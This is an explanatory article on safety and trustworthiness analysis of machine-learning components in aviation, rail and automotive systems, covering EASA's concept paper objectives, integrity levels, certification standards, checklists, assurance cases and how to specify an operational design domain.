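# Trustworthiness analysis of AI components in safety-critical systems: operational domain, out-of-distribution data, failure modes and degraded modes

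## Why an AI component needs its own safety analysis

A trustworthiness analysis is a structured assessment of an AI-based system that a developer carries out before detailed assurance work begins. The developer describes the system's purpose, operating conditions and risks. The method is part of safety engineering, which makers of aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices use to keep failures from injuring people. The analysis is needed because these industries have decades of experience with hardware and hand-written software but far less with components whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

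The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the most explicit version of trustworthiness analysis in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA expects the full analysis for every application, while the depth of the later assurance work varies with the risk. The analysis covers the AI component, meaning the part of the system that contains a trained model and the ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. EASA calls this the "AI/ML constituent".

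### From fault to harm

A system is safety-critical if its misbehaviour can injure people or do serious damage. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the example of automated emergency braking, in which the car monitors the road through its sensors, assesses the situation and overrides the driver when a collision is close. If the system fails to brake, the car hits whatever is in front, but if it brakes unnecessarily, the car behind may run into it. Making the system brake more readily therefore reduces the first risk and increases the second.

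Safety engineers divide the path to an accident into four stages. A *fault* is a defect, such as a cracked solder joint, a wrong line of code or a set of training images with no cyclists at dusk. A *failure* occurs when a part stops working as intended, and EASA's definition covers wrong output as well as no output. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car driving towards a cyclist without slowing down. The *harm* in this example is the collision with the cyclist.

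The chain of events can stop at any of these links. The missing pictures have no effect until a cyclist appears at dusk. Even then, a radar may detect the cyclist that the camera missed, or the driver may brake in time. Because the same misreading can be trivial in one design and deadly in another, an engineer has to trace a component's failure through the rest of the system before judging how much it matters.

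### Grading how rare a failure must be

Some failures will always happen, so engineers limit how often they may occur, based on how much harm they would do. Integrity levels grade these limits. European railways use Safety Integrity Levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and tie each to a tolerable hazard rate, which is how often one function may fail dangerously per hour of operation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, gives the bands below. The last column converts them into years for a function that runs continuously.

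| Level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is a SIL 4 function. Door management is SIL 3.

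The target accuracy for AI models is typically 80 to 99 per cent, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude is too low to meet the SIL rates. For example, a camera component that processes ten images a second with 99 per cent accuracy produces about 360 wrong outputs an hour, more than ten orders of magnitude above the SIL 4 limit.

The comparison is a little unfair, because accuracy is the share of inputs handled correctly, while a hazard rate measures how often dangerous events occur in a whole function. To convert one to the other, an engineer has to know which wrong outputs are dangerous, whether they occur singly or in long runs, and what else in the system would catch them. Still, a component working alone seems unlikely to close a gap of that size, and the Alstom paper reports that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

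Aviation also sets numerical targets for functions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the target for flight control as no more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The calculation behind such a figure leaves out software errors. EASA explains that, by convention, only hardware is considered to fail at random. Because a program doesn't wear out as a chip does, engineers assign it no failure rate and instead grade the rigour of its development. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A, where a software failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). The level determines which objectives the developer must meet and how much of the checking must be independent.

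The approach has a strong record. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. That claim does not cover crashes in which the software correctly followed a specification that was itself wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on data from one faulty sensor, as its design allowed. DO-178 guards against code that departs from its requirements, and it is unclear what would count as such a departure in a trained model.

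### Making a perception component

Suppose an aircraft has a forward-facing camera and a program that reads the signs beside the taxiway. It would be hard to write rules for recognizing a sign that still work in glare, in rain or when the sign is dirty. Machine learning replaces the rules with a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on many adjustable values called weights.

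The engineers collect pictures, and people label each one with the correct reading. The engineers then divide the pictures into three sets.

The *training set* determines the weights. The learning algorithm runs a picture through the network, a cost function measures how far the output is from the label, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times.

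The *validation set* serves for the choices that the algorithm does not make, such as the number of layers in the network. The engineers train several versions and keep the one that does best on these pictures. (Systems engineers use the same word differently: to validate a requirement is to check that it is correct and complete.)

The *test set* is used last, to measure how the chosen network performs on pictures that were not used to develop it. It can no longer do this once someone has used it to choose between versions, because the winner may simply suit those particular pictures. For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point of the test set to appear in the other two sets, and it also asks for a degree of statistical independence. The second condition matters because two video frames of one sign, taken a tenth of a second apart, are different data points but nearly the same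 picture.

The engineers then freeze the model. They fix the weights, convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and leave it unchanged in operation. Running the model on new inputs is called *inference*. For now, EASA's Issue 02 rules out the alternative, online learning, in which the weights keep changing in service.

### What conventional assurance loses

According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), DO-178 requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that all code has a purpose and no requirement goes unaddressed. Developers then derive tests from the requirements. A sign reader made by training does not fit this process in several ways.

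The first problem lies in the requirements. An engineer can write "the component shall read signs in rain", but the network's behaviour in rain depends on the rainy pictures in its training set. As Rueß and Burton put it, data specify the behaviour of such a component. If the set contains drizzle but no downpours, the specification has a gap that a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not find. Labelling errors can also go unnoticed. If labellers consistently confuse two similar signs, the network learns the confusion, and a test set labelled by the same people will score it as correct.

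EASA responds by making data quality a separate requirement. The developer has to specify, among other things, where the data come from, how they are annotated and how completely they cover the intended conditions. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

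Tracing also fails for a neural network. Its code is short and generic, mostly matrix arithmetic, and would look much the same if the network read handwriting instead of signs. Everything specific to signs is in the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to their functions, and so conclude that a developer cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C for a trained model.

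Code coverage is also a poor check on a neural network. Developers measure how much of the code their requirements-based tests exercise, because code that no test reached may do something nobody asked for. The simplest measure counts the statements executed. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These measures suit programs with many branches, but a neural network has hardly any. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100 per cent of the code, which gives no information about how the network will handle the next input.

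*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) states that full MC/DC for neural networks is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function each unit applies to its result. A smooth function such as tanh has no branches to cover. The popular ReLU function passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit acts as a switch, and a thousand units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. This is consistent with the one-picture result, which concerned lines of code rather than switches. Neither count shows whether the component can read a wet sign. Attention has therefore moved from covering the code to covering the conditions of use, as *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes for aviation.

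The last difficulty is that errors in a neural network are harder to isolate and correct. When a hand-coded program for reading road signs confuses two signs, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and show that the mistake has gone. In a network, the weights that produce the wrong answer also produce many right ones. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean on this: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

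*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* goes on to discuss systems that can answer the same input differently each time because they pick their outputs partly by chance. Many language models work this way, but a frozen sign reader normally gives the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it sees the same picture. Chance enters through the pictures it encounters. A network that misreads one sign in ten thousand on clear days might misread one in fifty in sleet, with the same weights. Its error rate depends on both the network and its surroundings, so a figure quoted without the conditions means very little.

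EASA therefore asks developers to choose performance measures from which they can estimate the probability of each kind of failure, much as they would for hardware. This breaks with the convention for software, and EASA concedes that relating these probabilities to a safety analysis is difficult. Its overall criterion is that a system with an AI component should be at least as safe as an equivalent traditional one.

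The existing standards still apply in full to the conventional software around the model. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a developer can meet them for the model too, at level D, the lowest level that carries any safety effect. In their scheme, training takes place outside the software process, which receives the finished network as a detailed design to be turned into code. This works because level D omits most of the objectives that a network cannot meet, including those for detailed design and structural coverage. Many of these objectives return at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) tried that level with a component much like the one above, found no relevant measure of how well tests cover the network's detailed requirements, and left structural coverage of its code out of scope.

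EASA is correspondingly cautious. Under Issue 02, it will not at first accept AI components that contain level A or B items, and it will accept only level D if the training used unlabelled data. In June, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 for comment, which would extend the guidance to more AI techniques and to operations with no person present.

### Five questions

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering makes three assumptions: a responsible person can take over, the system behaves deterministically enough to test, and its operating context is well defined. The first fails for emergency braking, which has to act faster than a driver could. The third fails on an open road, where no one can list in advance everything that may appear. A safety analysis of an AI component has to replace what these assumptions provided, and it does this by answering five questions.

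1. **Where may the component be used?** The answer is its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to work, stated as parameters and ranges. Without it no error rate has a meaning.
2. **How do we notice that it is elsewhere?** A network usually returns an answer for a picture unlike anything in its training set, an *out-of-distribution* input, just as it does for a familiar one. Something else, a *runtime monitor*, has to raise the alert.
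3. **How can it fail, and how often?** The sign reader may miss a sign, misread it, report one that is not there or answer too late. Each of these *failure modes* has its own consequences and needs its own estimate.
4. **What happens then?** The system needs a *fallback*, meaning a function, procedure or person that takes over, and often a *degraded mode*, in which it carries on with reduced capability.
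5. **How is it changed?** Airports replace their signs and cameras age, a *drift* away from the training data that may call for retraining. Retraining produces new weights, and the old test results describe a component that is no longer in service.

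## The steps of a trustworthiness analysis and the published checklists

EASA divides the trustworthiness analysis into numbered objectives that the applicant (normally the company seeking approval for its system) has to meet. Letters mark the stage: CO for the description of the system, CL for its classification, SA for safety, IS for information security and ET for ethics. For most objectives, EASA also suggests a method, which it calls an "anticipated means of compliance".

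The trustworthiness analysis is the first of four building blocks in EASA's concept paper. The others cover the development of the model, the people who work with it, and *safety risk mitigation*, which means adding protection around a component that nobody can fully explain. An applicant who only partly meets an objective on learning or explainability may compensate with such protection. EASA does not allow this for the analysis itself, so an applicant cannot use a good monitor to make up for a vague description of the system's purpose.

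### Describing the system

The taxiway sign reader described earlier might mark each sign it reads on a cockpit map so the pilots can check where they are.

Under CO-01, the applicant starts from the planned operation and lists the end users, with each user's role, responsibilities and expected training, and how closely the user will work with the AI. Here the users are two pilots who know airport signs and remain responsible for steering.

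For CO-02, the applicant takes that list and adds each user's goals and high-level tasks. "Taxi from the runway to the stand along the cleared route" is at the right level, but "Recognize a black letter on a yellow background" is too detailed, because no pilot does that together with the system.

CO-03 sets the system boundary, which depends on the branch of aviation. For aircraft, EASA cites a standard that defines a system as related items arranged to perform a function. The European regulation on air traffic management also includes procedures and people in the system. If the sign reader were used in a control tower instead of a cockpit, the controller would be part of the system under analysis.

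The work now splits into two activities that inform each other. One is writing the *concept of operations* (CO-04), which describes, from the users' side, how people will operate the system. The applicant starts with the users, tasks and boundary and adds scenarios, the division of work between human and AI, the operational domain (OD), and any known risks. A scenario is a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event. For example, fog closes in, the sign reader stops recognizing signs, and the crew halts the aircraft and calls the tower. EASA expects both normal scenarios and ones like this, in which the system performs badly.

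The operational domain must also record dependencies between conditions, such as a lower top speed in rain. The applicant later refines this domain into the operational design domain (ODD) of the AI component. EASA calls a precise concept of operations essential for collecting representative data. If the document leaves out night operations, for example, the engineers have no reason to collect pictures taken at night.

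Under CO-05, the applicant documents how it gathered users' input and what it did with that input. EASA expects user representatives to take part from planning through to approval.

The second activity is the functional analysis (CO-06), in which the applicant breaks the system's functions into smaller ones and assigns each to a part. In the sign reader, a conventional program might crop the camera image, the network might read the sign, and a second conventional program might check the reading against the airport map. The resulting tree of functions shows which ones depend on a trained model. Engineers need this tree for the component's requirements and for the hazard assessment.

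### Choosing the AI level

After identifying the tasks and functions, the applicant classifies the system (CL-01). EASA's levels rise as the human gives up more authority, meaning the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
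| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, while the user can check and override everything | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, sharing tasks with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

The sign reader is at level 1A as long as it only displays what it has read. It would be at 1B if it also proposed a choice of routes, and at 2A if it steered the aircraft while the pilots watched. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that can renegotiate the division of tasks in conversation. Its example of 3A is a fleet of drones supervised by an operator who ends a flight when an alert comes.

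The classification follows the high-level tasks from CO-02, and EASA warns against splitting the system into small functions at this step. In the sign reader, for example, the network identifies a shape as a B, and no pilot supervises that decision. An applicant who classified this function by itself would assign far too high a level.

If several AI levels fit, the highest applies, and if in doubt, the applicant assumes the higher level. The AI level is based on the most the system can do, so it stays the same even if a sensor failure lowers a car's or an aircraft's degree of automation.

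The level and a separate measure of the damage a failure could cause then help determine which of the later objectives apply. A system with a low AI level can still pose a high risk. For example, if a system that only displays the letter on a sign misreads it, a pilot who trusts the display can taxi onto an active runway.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the upper half of the scale. In Halldale's undated trade article *Navigating the Runway*, it cautions against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. The dispute may not be urgent, since Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at 3B until 2050.

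### The safety assessment

The applicant next carries out a safety assessment (SA-01), which begins with a *functional hazard assessment*, as for any aircraft system. The engineers take each function from the functional analysis, ask what happens if it fails in the situations described in the concept of operations, and grade the severity of the result. They derive safety objectives and a preliminary design from these grades. EASA adds nine sub-steps for AI to this procedure.

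| Sub-step | The applicant starts from | The applicant produces |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01-1 | The functional breakdown and the severity of each failure | An assurance level for each AI component |
| SA-01-2 | The safety objectives | Performance measures that reflect the component's reliability |
| SA-01-3 | The OD and the ODD | Monitoring, and functions that keep operation safe outside them |
| SA-01-4 | The component, its sensors and its data | A classified list of sources of uncertainty |
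| SA-01-5 | That list | Reduced noise, and an assessment of what the remaining noise does to the system |
| SA-01-6 | The component's inputs, outputs and processing steps | A list of failure modes, with a means of detecting each |
| SA-01-7 | Measured performance | A cautious estimate of how probable each failure mode is |
| SA-01-8 | The *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error on development data and on new data | Safety margins on the performance requirements |
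| SA-01-9 | The finished implementation | Evidence that it meets the safety requirements |

The first sub-step contains the ban on levels A and B, which Issue 02 extends to the corresponding top levels for air traffic systems. The sub-step also forbids developing independent items inside an AI component to a lower level than the function requires. Conventional design often allows this for two independent items, because both would have to fail before anything dangerous happened. EASA does allow different AI components in one system to have different levels.

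For SA-01-4, the applicant sorts uncertainty into two types. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a training set without snow, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or careless labeling, and some of it always remains. The safety assessment covers only the aleatory type. EASA leaves the epistemic type to the objectives for learning, so an applicant cannot finish the safety assessment before the model exists.

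The same is true of SA-01-7 and SA-01-8, because both need measurements of a trained model. EASA expects some iteration. If the generalisation gap requires margins that the component cannot meet, the applicant either constrains the training further or changes the system design. The analysis therefore starts before the detailed assurance work, but the applicant fills in the last entries after much of that work is complete.

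SA-01-9 requires an applicant who relies on two independent items to check that their errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same images may well misread the same sign, whereas uncorrelated errors are often a fair assumption for ordinary hardware, since two chips seldom fail in the same second by chance.

Two further objectives extend the assessment into service. Under SA-02, the applicant decides which data to record in operation, and under SA-03, it sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. It can then use these to check whether its design assumptions, particularly those about the ODD, still hold.

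### Security and ethics

In the security assessment (IS-01 to IS-03), the applicant identifies attacks that could affect safety, chooses countermeasures and tests them. EASA names three kinds of attack specific to machine learning. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker makes small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. In an *oracle* attack, the attacker sends chosen inputs to a model to learn how it behaves. EASA expects that the initial protection of an AI application may lose effectiveness faster than that of standard aviation technology.

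The ethics assessment (ET-01) borrows from the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which EASA has reworded for aviation. It covers privacy, unfair bias, environmental effects and the loss of human skills, among other subjects. One objective, ET-02, bears directly on safety. It rules out systems that could create overreliance, which EASA judges by whether the user can still oversee the system. EASA's later proposed rules move overreliance to the part on human factors (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

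### From guidance to rules

Issue 02 is a concept paper, not law. It can still be applied in practice because EASA can attach *special conditions* to a certification project where existing rules do not cover a new technology. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is such a condition, and it prescribes the first version of the guidance, which covered only level 1. According to EASA, certification projects already apply the first two concept papers through special conditions.

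EASA is preparing binding rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It intends to amend existing regulations ranging from aircrew and controller licensing to aerodromes. On 10 November 2025 it published a first Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each branch of aviation.

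EASA told Halldale that the proposal deliberately sets boundaries, "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", and still rules out learning during operation. EASA did not specify which levels are excluded, so it is unclear whether the limit still falls between levels B and C.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It covers level 3, reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, where a program draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. It also adds a level 0 at the bottom of the scale, for systems that EASA describes as analysing information without interacting directly with an end user or influencing a decision. EASA expects this to be the last concept paper under its current roadmap.

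The structure of the analysis has changed little. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the opening chapters of the 239-page document, reports that applicants must still perform the full analysis. It also describes a new idea, *net safety benefit*. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level. A governance board at EASA would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This would loosen Issue 02, which allows no reduction inside an AI component. The commentary does not cover whether levels A and B stay closed.

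Applicants who have already worked through Issue 02 can reuse many of their answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the learning objectives in the two versions. The objective on testing a trained model against its requirements is almost word for word the same. The objective on generalisation, LM-04, is split into one part for bounds the applicant derives in advance and another for what it can show afterwards. The new codes have prefixes such as SU and SURK, which seem to mark the techniques an objective covers (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and knowledge-based systems).

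In parallel, industry is writing its own standard through a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gave December 2026 as the target date. Regulators accept DO-178C, which also came from industry, as a way of complying with their rules, so they might accept ED-324 similarly for trained models.

The EU AI Act, which provides the legal background, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. These dates matter less for aviation than for other sectors, because the Act applies to aircraft through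 EASA's own rules.

### Two checklists from outside aviation

EASA borrowed ALTAI, a voluntary self-assessment list, for its ethics assessment. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the list in 2020 for any organization that develops or uses AI, not specifically for safety-critical systems. Its questions fall under seven headings: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Only the second heading deals mainly with what SA-01 covers.

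Borg, Bronson, Christensson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, applied the list to SMIRK, an experimental safety system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians in front of a car. While still developing SMIRK, the team went through the list to see which questions applied and how to satisfy them.

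Most of the list applied. The team concluded that it could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency, which is plausible because a driver is unlikely to mistake a pedestrian detector for a person or become attached to it. The questions on society and the environment were relevant, but a company that supplies one function to a carmaker could not answer them alone. Borg and colleagues recommended creating versions of the list for different stages of development, adapting it for each industry, and removing repeated questions.

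The trial was an illustrative case study of one project, with no comparison team that worked without the list. It gives a fair idea of whether developers can use ALTAI on a driver-assistance system, but it was not designed to measure whether using the list made SMIRK safer.

The *AI Assessment Catalog*, which the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany published in 2021, is closer to an engineering procedure. The developer first writes a profile of the application, then grades the possible damage as low, medium or high in each of six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. A low grade needs only a written justification. For a medium or high grade, the developer analyses the risks, sets measurable targets and documents its measures for the data, the model, the surrounding system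 and its operation. The final step is to weigh the dimensions against one another, because a measure that helps one can harm another. For example, more transparency about the training data may conflict with data protection.

EASA and Fraunhofer both adjust the effort to the risk, but at different points. Under Fraunhofer's catalogue, a developer can stop assessing a whole dimension early by showing that its risk is low. EASA reduces the effort only in the later assurance work. The catalogue's rule requires less work, but its drawback for safety-critical systems is that the developer has to judge the risk early, when they know least about how the component fails.

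Another gap for an aviation engineer is that neither ALTAI nor the catalogue has a fixed link to hazard rates or assurance levels, because both have to suit loan-scoring programs as well as trains. A developer who works through either one still needs their own industry's safety standard to find out how good the system must be.

### Lists and arguments

An applicant can complete a checklist without showing that the system is safe. Many of EASA's objectives require the applicant to identify, define or document something, and a careful but mistaken document can satisfy that wording. The alternative is an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The author divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them, and a reader can then challenge any step.

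Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and colleagues (2021) at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method of this kind for machine learning. It has six stages, from setting the scope through safety requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. In each stage, the developer produces evidence and fits it into a ready-made argument pattern. AMLAS was also tested on SMIRK. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), Borg, Henriksson, Socha and colleagues published a complete safety case for the system's machine-learning component. They kept the operational design domain deliberately minimal and ran the system in a simulator, so the safety claim covers only a narrow set of simulated conditions. Still, the safety case contains a claim that could be refuted, which a completed ALTAI list does not.

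Arguments have their own weakness, since people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find reasons why it is. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby therefore want developers to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim or a piece of evidence might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each. This helps only with doubts that occur to somebody, so an argument can leave out cyber-attacks entirely and still read smoothly.

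A checklist makes omissions easier to spot. If the applicant has nothing to enter under IS-01, the reviewer sees an empty field, even without having thought of cyber-attacks. Similarly, SMIRK's developers discovered through the questions on society and the environment that nobody on the project could answer them. But a checklist reveals gaps only in the topics it covers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* objects that neither NPA 2025-07 nor the planned ED-324 specifies a structural test for when the document that governs an AI system is complete. An applicant can therefore fill in every field without knowing whether the list covers everything it should.

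The two approaches can be combined. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers wrote a full certification argument for a drone collision-avoidance system and linked each piece of evidence to an objective of the future industry standard. A reader can use the argument to see why the evidence matters and the objectives to check whether any is missing.

The paper by Christensen and colleagues illustrates what can go wrong when someone reads a single objective in isolation. They worked on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one horizontal and one vertical, which recommend a manoeuvre when another aircraft comes close. The correct recommendations are in tables too large for current avionics, so the researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them. They tested the networks on every entry and found them right for 99.65 per cent in the horizontal system and 97.77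 per cent in the vertical one. They then put the entries the networks got wrong in a small correction table, which the system consults first. Because the combined system makes no errors on the tables, they consider LM-04, the objective on generalisation, met with a gap of exactly zero.

That is correct for the points in the tables, but real aircraft also fly between those points. There the system rounds to the nearest entry, and the proof does not cover this rounding. The horizontal tables also assume that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standard for the real system covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues state both limits and present the work as a demonstration of a method. But a reviewer who looked only at the entry for LM-04 would find a perfect result, and would have to compare it with the operational domain under CO-04 to see how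 little of real flight it covers.

An assurance case would have required that comparison, because the tables alone could not support the claim about safe flight. With a checklist, whether anyone makes the comparison depends on the reviewer. In its September 2026 paper, EASA advises aviation authorities that the themes of its framework are most useful together, "rather than as separate checklists".

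## Specifying the operational design domain

The operational domain (OD) in the concept of operations describes the conditions in which the whole system works. For the taxiway sign reader, these might be taxiing by day or night, in rain, at up to 30 knots. The engineers who train the network also need to know what inputs the component receives in those conditions, such as how dark or blurred the camera image may be. They record this as the component's operational design domain (ODD).

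EASA draws this distinction between system and component, but other industries use the terms differently. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that road engineers use ODD for the conditions of the whole automated vehicle, which is roughly what aviation calls the OD. In rail, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 of May 2025 defines an ODD as an operational domain in which an AI system, or a feature of one, is designed to function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues adopt this definition, which can apply to either a whole system or a component. Comparing ODDs from two industries therefore requires checking whether each describes a vehicle or a component.

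A component's ODD is often narrower than the system's OD, because the component does only part of the system's work. It can also be wider, which *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) allows for the sake of robustness. Engineers might, for example, train the sign reader on heavier rain than the aircraft will taxi in, so that the network still works well at the limit of the OD.

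### Choosing parameters and ranges

To write an ODD, engineers choose parameters, give each a range, record which ranges depend on each other, and trace each parameter to a requirement and to data. These steps easily go wrong, as a weld-inspection project at the carmaker Renault shows.

People currently check the welding seams on Renault's car bodies. The planned AI component would sort photographs of the seams into good, defective and unknown, and an operator would look only at the defective and unknown ones. The worst error is to call a defective weld good, since nobody would check it afterwards.

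Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use the project as a simple example of an ODD. They write that experts limited the brightness of the image, allowed rotation of up to 30° either way and let the piece shift by up to 5 millimetres. The research programme Confiance AI, which turned the task into a public competition in 2025, gives different figures. The table compares the ODD in the programme's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* with the robustness test in its *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*.

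| Parameter | Range in the ODD | Range in the robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −10° to +10° | −30° to +30° |
| Shift | 5 mm, about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels along each axis |
| Brightness | 60 to 140 "lumens" | Until the weld is no longer visible |
| Blur | Variable, with no limit given | Until the weld is no longer visible |

The figure of 30° seems to come from the test. Testing a wider range than the ODD does no harm, but in a full-resolution image, the test covers less than a third of the shift the ODD permits. An engineer would find this gap by tracing the 5 millimetres to a requirement, and from there to test images.

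Factory staff measure the position of a car body in millimetres, but the network receives pixels, so the shift must also be converted. Werner and colleagues call this step *attribute projection*. In the weld project, the conversion depends on the seam and the camera position, so someone has to repeat it whenever the camera moves.

Brightness is harder to specify, because lumens measure a lamp's output, which doesn't determine how bright a photograph is. Confiance AI's *Dataset Description* lists brightness as a percentage instead, and its *FAQ* sets the limit at the point where a person can no longer see the weld. A program cannot apply the *FAQ*'s rule directly, and people can disagree about it. When a participant asked about one dark image, the organisers called it ambiguous.

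The list of parameters also looks incomplete. The organisers treat an image as outside the domain if something hides the weld, but obstruction is not one of the four parameters, so an image can satisfy every stated range and still be useless.

### Ranges that depend on each other

Two separate ranges form a rectangle and three form a box, and every point inside counts as permitted. Real conditions rarely fill the box.

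If the weld camera keeps its shutter open longer in poor light, the vibration of the production line will blur dark images more than bright ones. A very dark, perfectly sharp image would lie within both ranges, but this camera would never produce one, so engineers could not collect data for the whole box.

Other combinations occur, but the tests may miss them. Confiance AI calculates one robustness score each for blur, brightness, rotation and shift, then takes a weighted average. A network could score well on brightness and rotation separately and still fail on a dim image of a rotated weld. The project seems to have made some images with combined alterations, since *Renault Welding inspection*, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's later description of the data, includes a field for the order of multiple alterations. But the four scores don't measure the effect of these combinations.

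The box can be much larger than the region in which the component works. Suppose the network tolerates any one of the four disturbances at full strength, but tolerates a mixture only if the strengths total at most 100 per cent. With two disturbances, the safe region is a triangle that fills half the square. With four, it fills only 1/24 of the box, or about 4 per cent.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the parameters and their ranges the *taxonomy* of an ODD, and the relationships between them its *ontology*. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. Engineers can record a simple dependency as a condition, such as "in rain, no faster than 15 knots", or as an inequality. But a set of linear inequalities can only describe a region with flat sides, so it fits a curved relationship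 badly. Some relationships, such as those involving weather, are almost impossible to write down in advance.

### Starting from expert knowledge

Experts traditionally build an ODD by filling in a taxonomy. The standard for roads, ISO 34503, sorts conditions into three groups: *scenery* (fixed things such as roads), *environment* (weather and radio connections), and *dynamic elements* (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The experts mark each condition as included or excluded and give its values. They assume that anything they leave out does not affect the system, and they have to check that assumption later.

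DIN DKE SPEC 99004 plays a similar role for rail and sets out a life cycle for the ODD. Of the ten purposes it lists for an ODD, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues emphasize one, which is that written limits let engineers work out which sensors or data they need to detect when the system has crossed them. They propose that developers define the ODD after acquiring suitable data and compare it with production data from then on. They warn that changing an ODD is slow and costly, and hope that standardization will reduce the effort.

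Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, adapt the road taxonomy to aviation and continue from there down to the network. Their method has five steps:

1. Write the concept of operations.
2. Specify the OD in a table.
3. Break down the system's functions and find those that use AI.
4. Derive an ODD for each AI component.
5. Choose the inputs and architecture of each network.

The first three steps produce documents that EASA's trustworthiness analysis already requires. The fourth adds columns to the table for each parameter's distribution and the sensor that measures that parameter.

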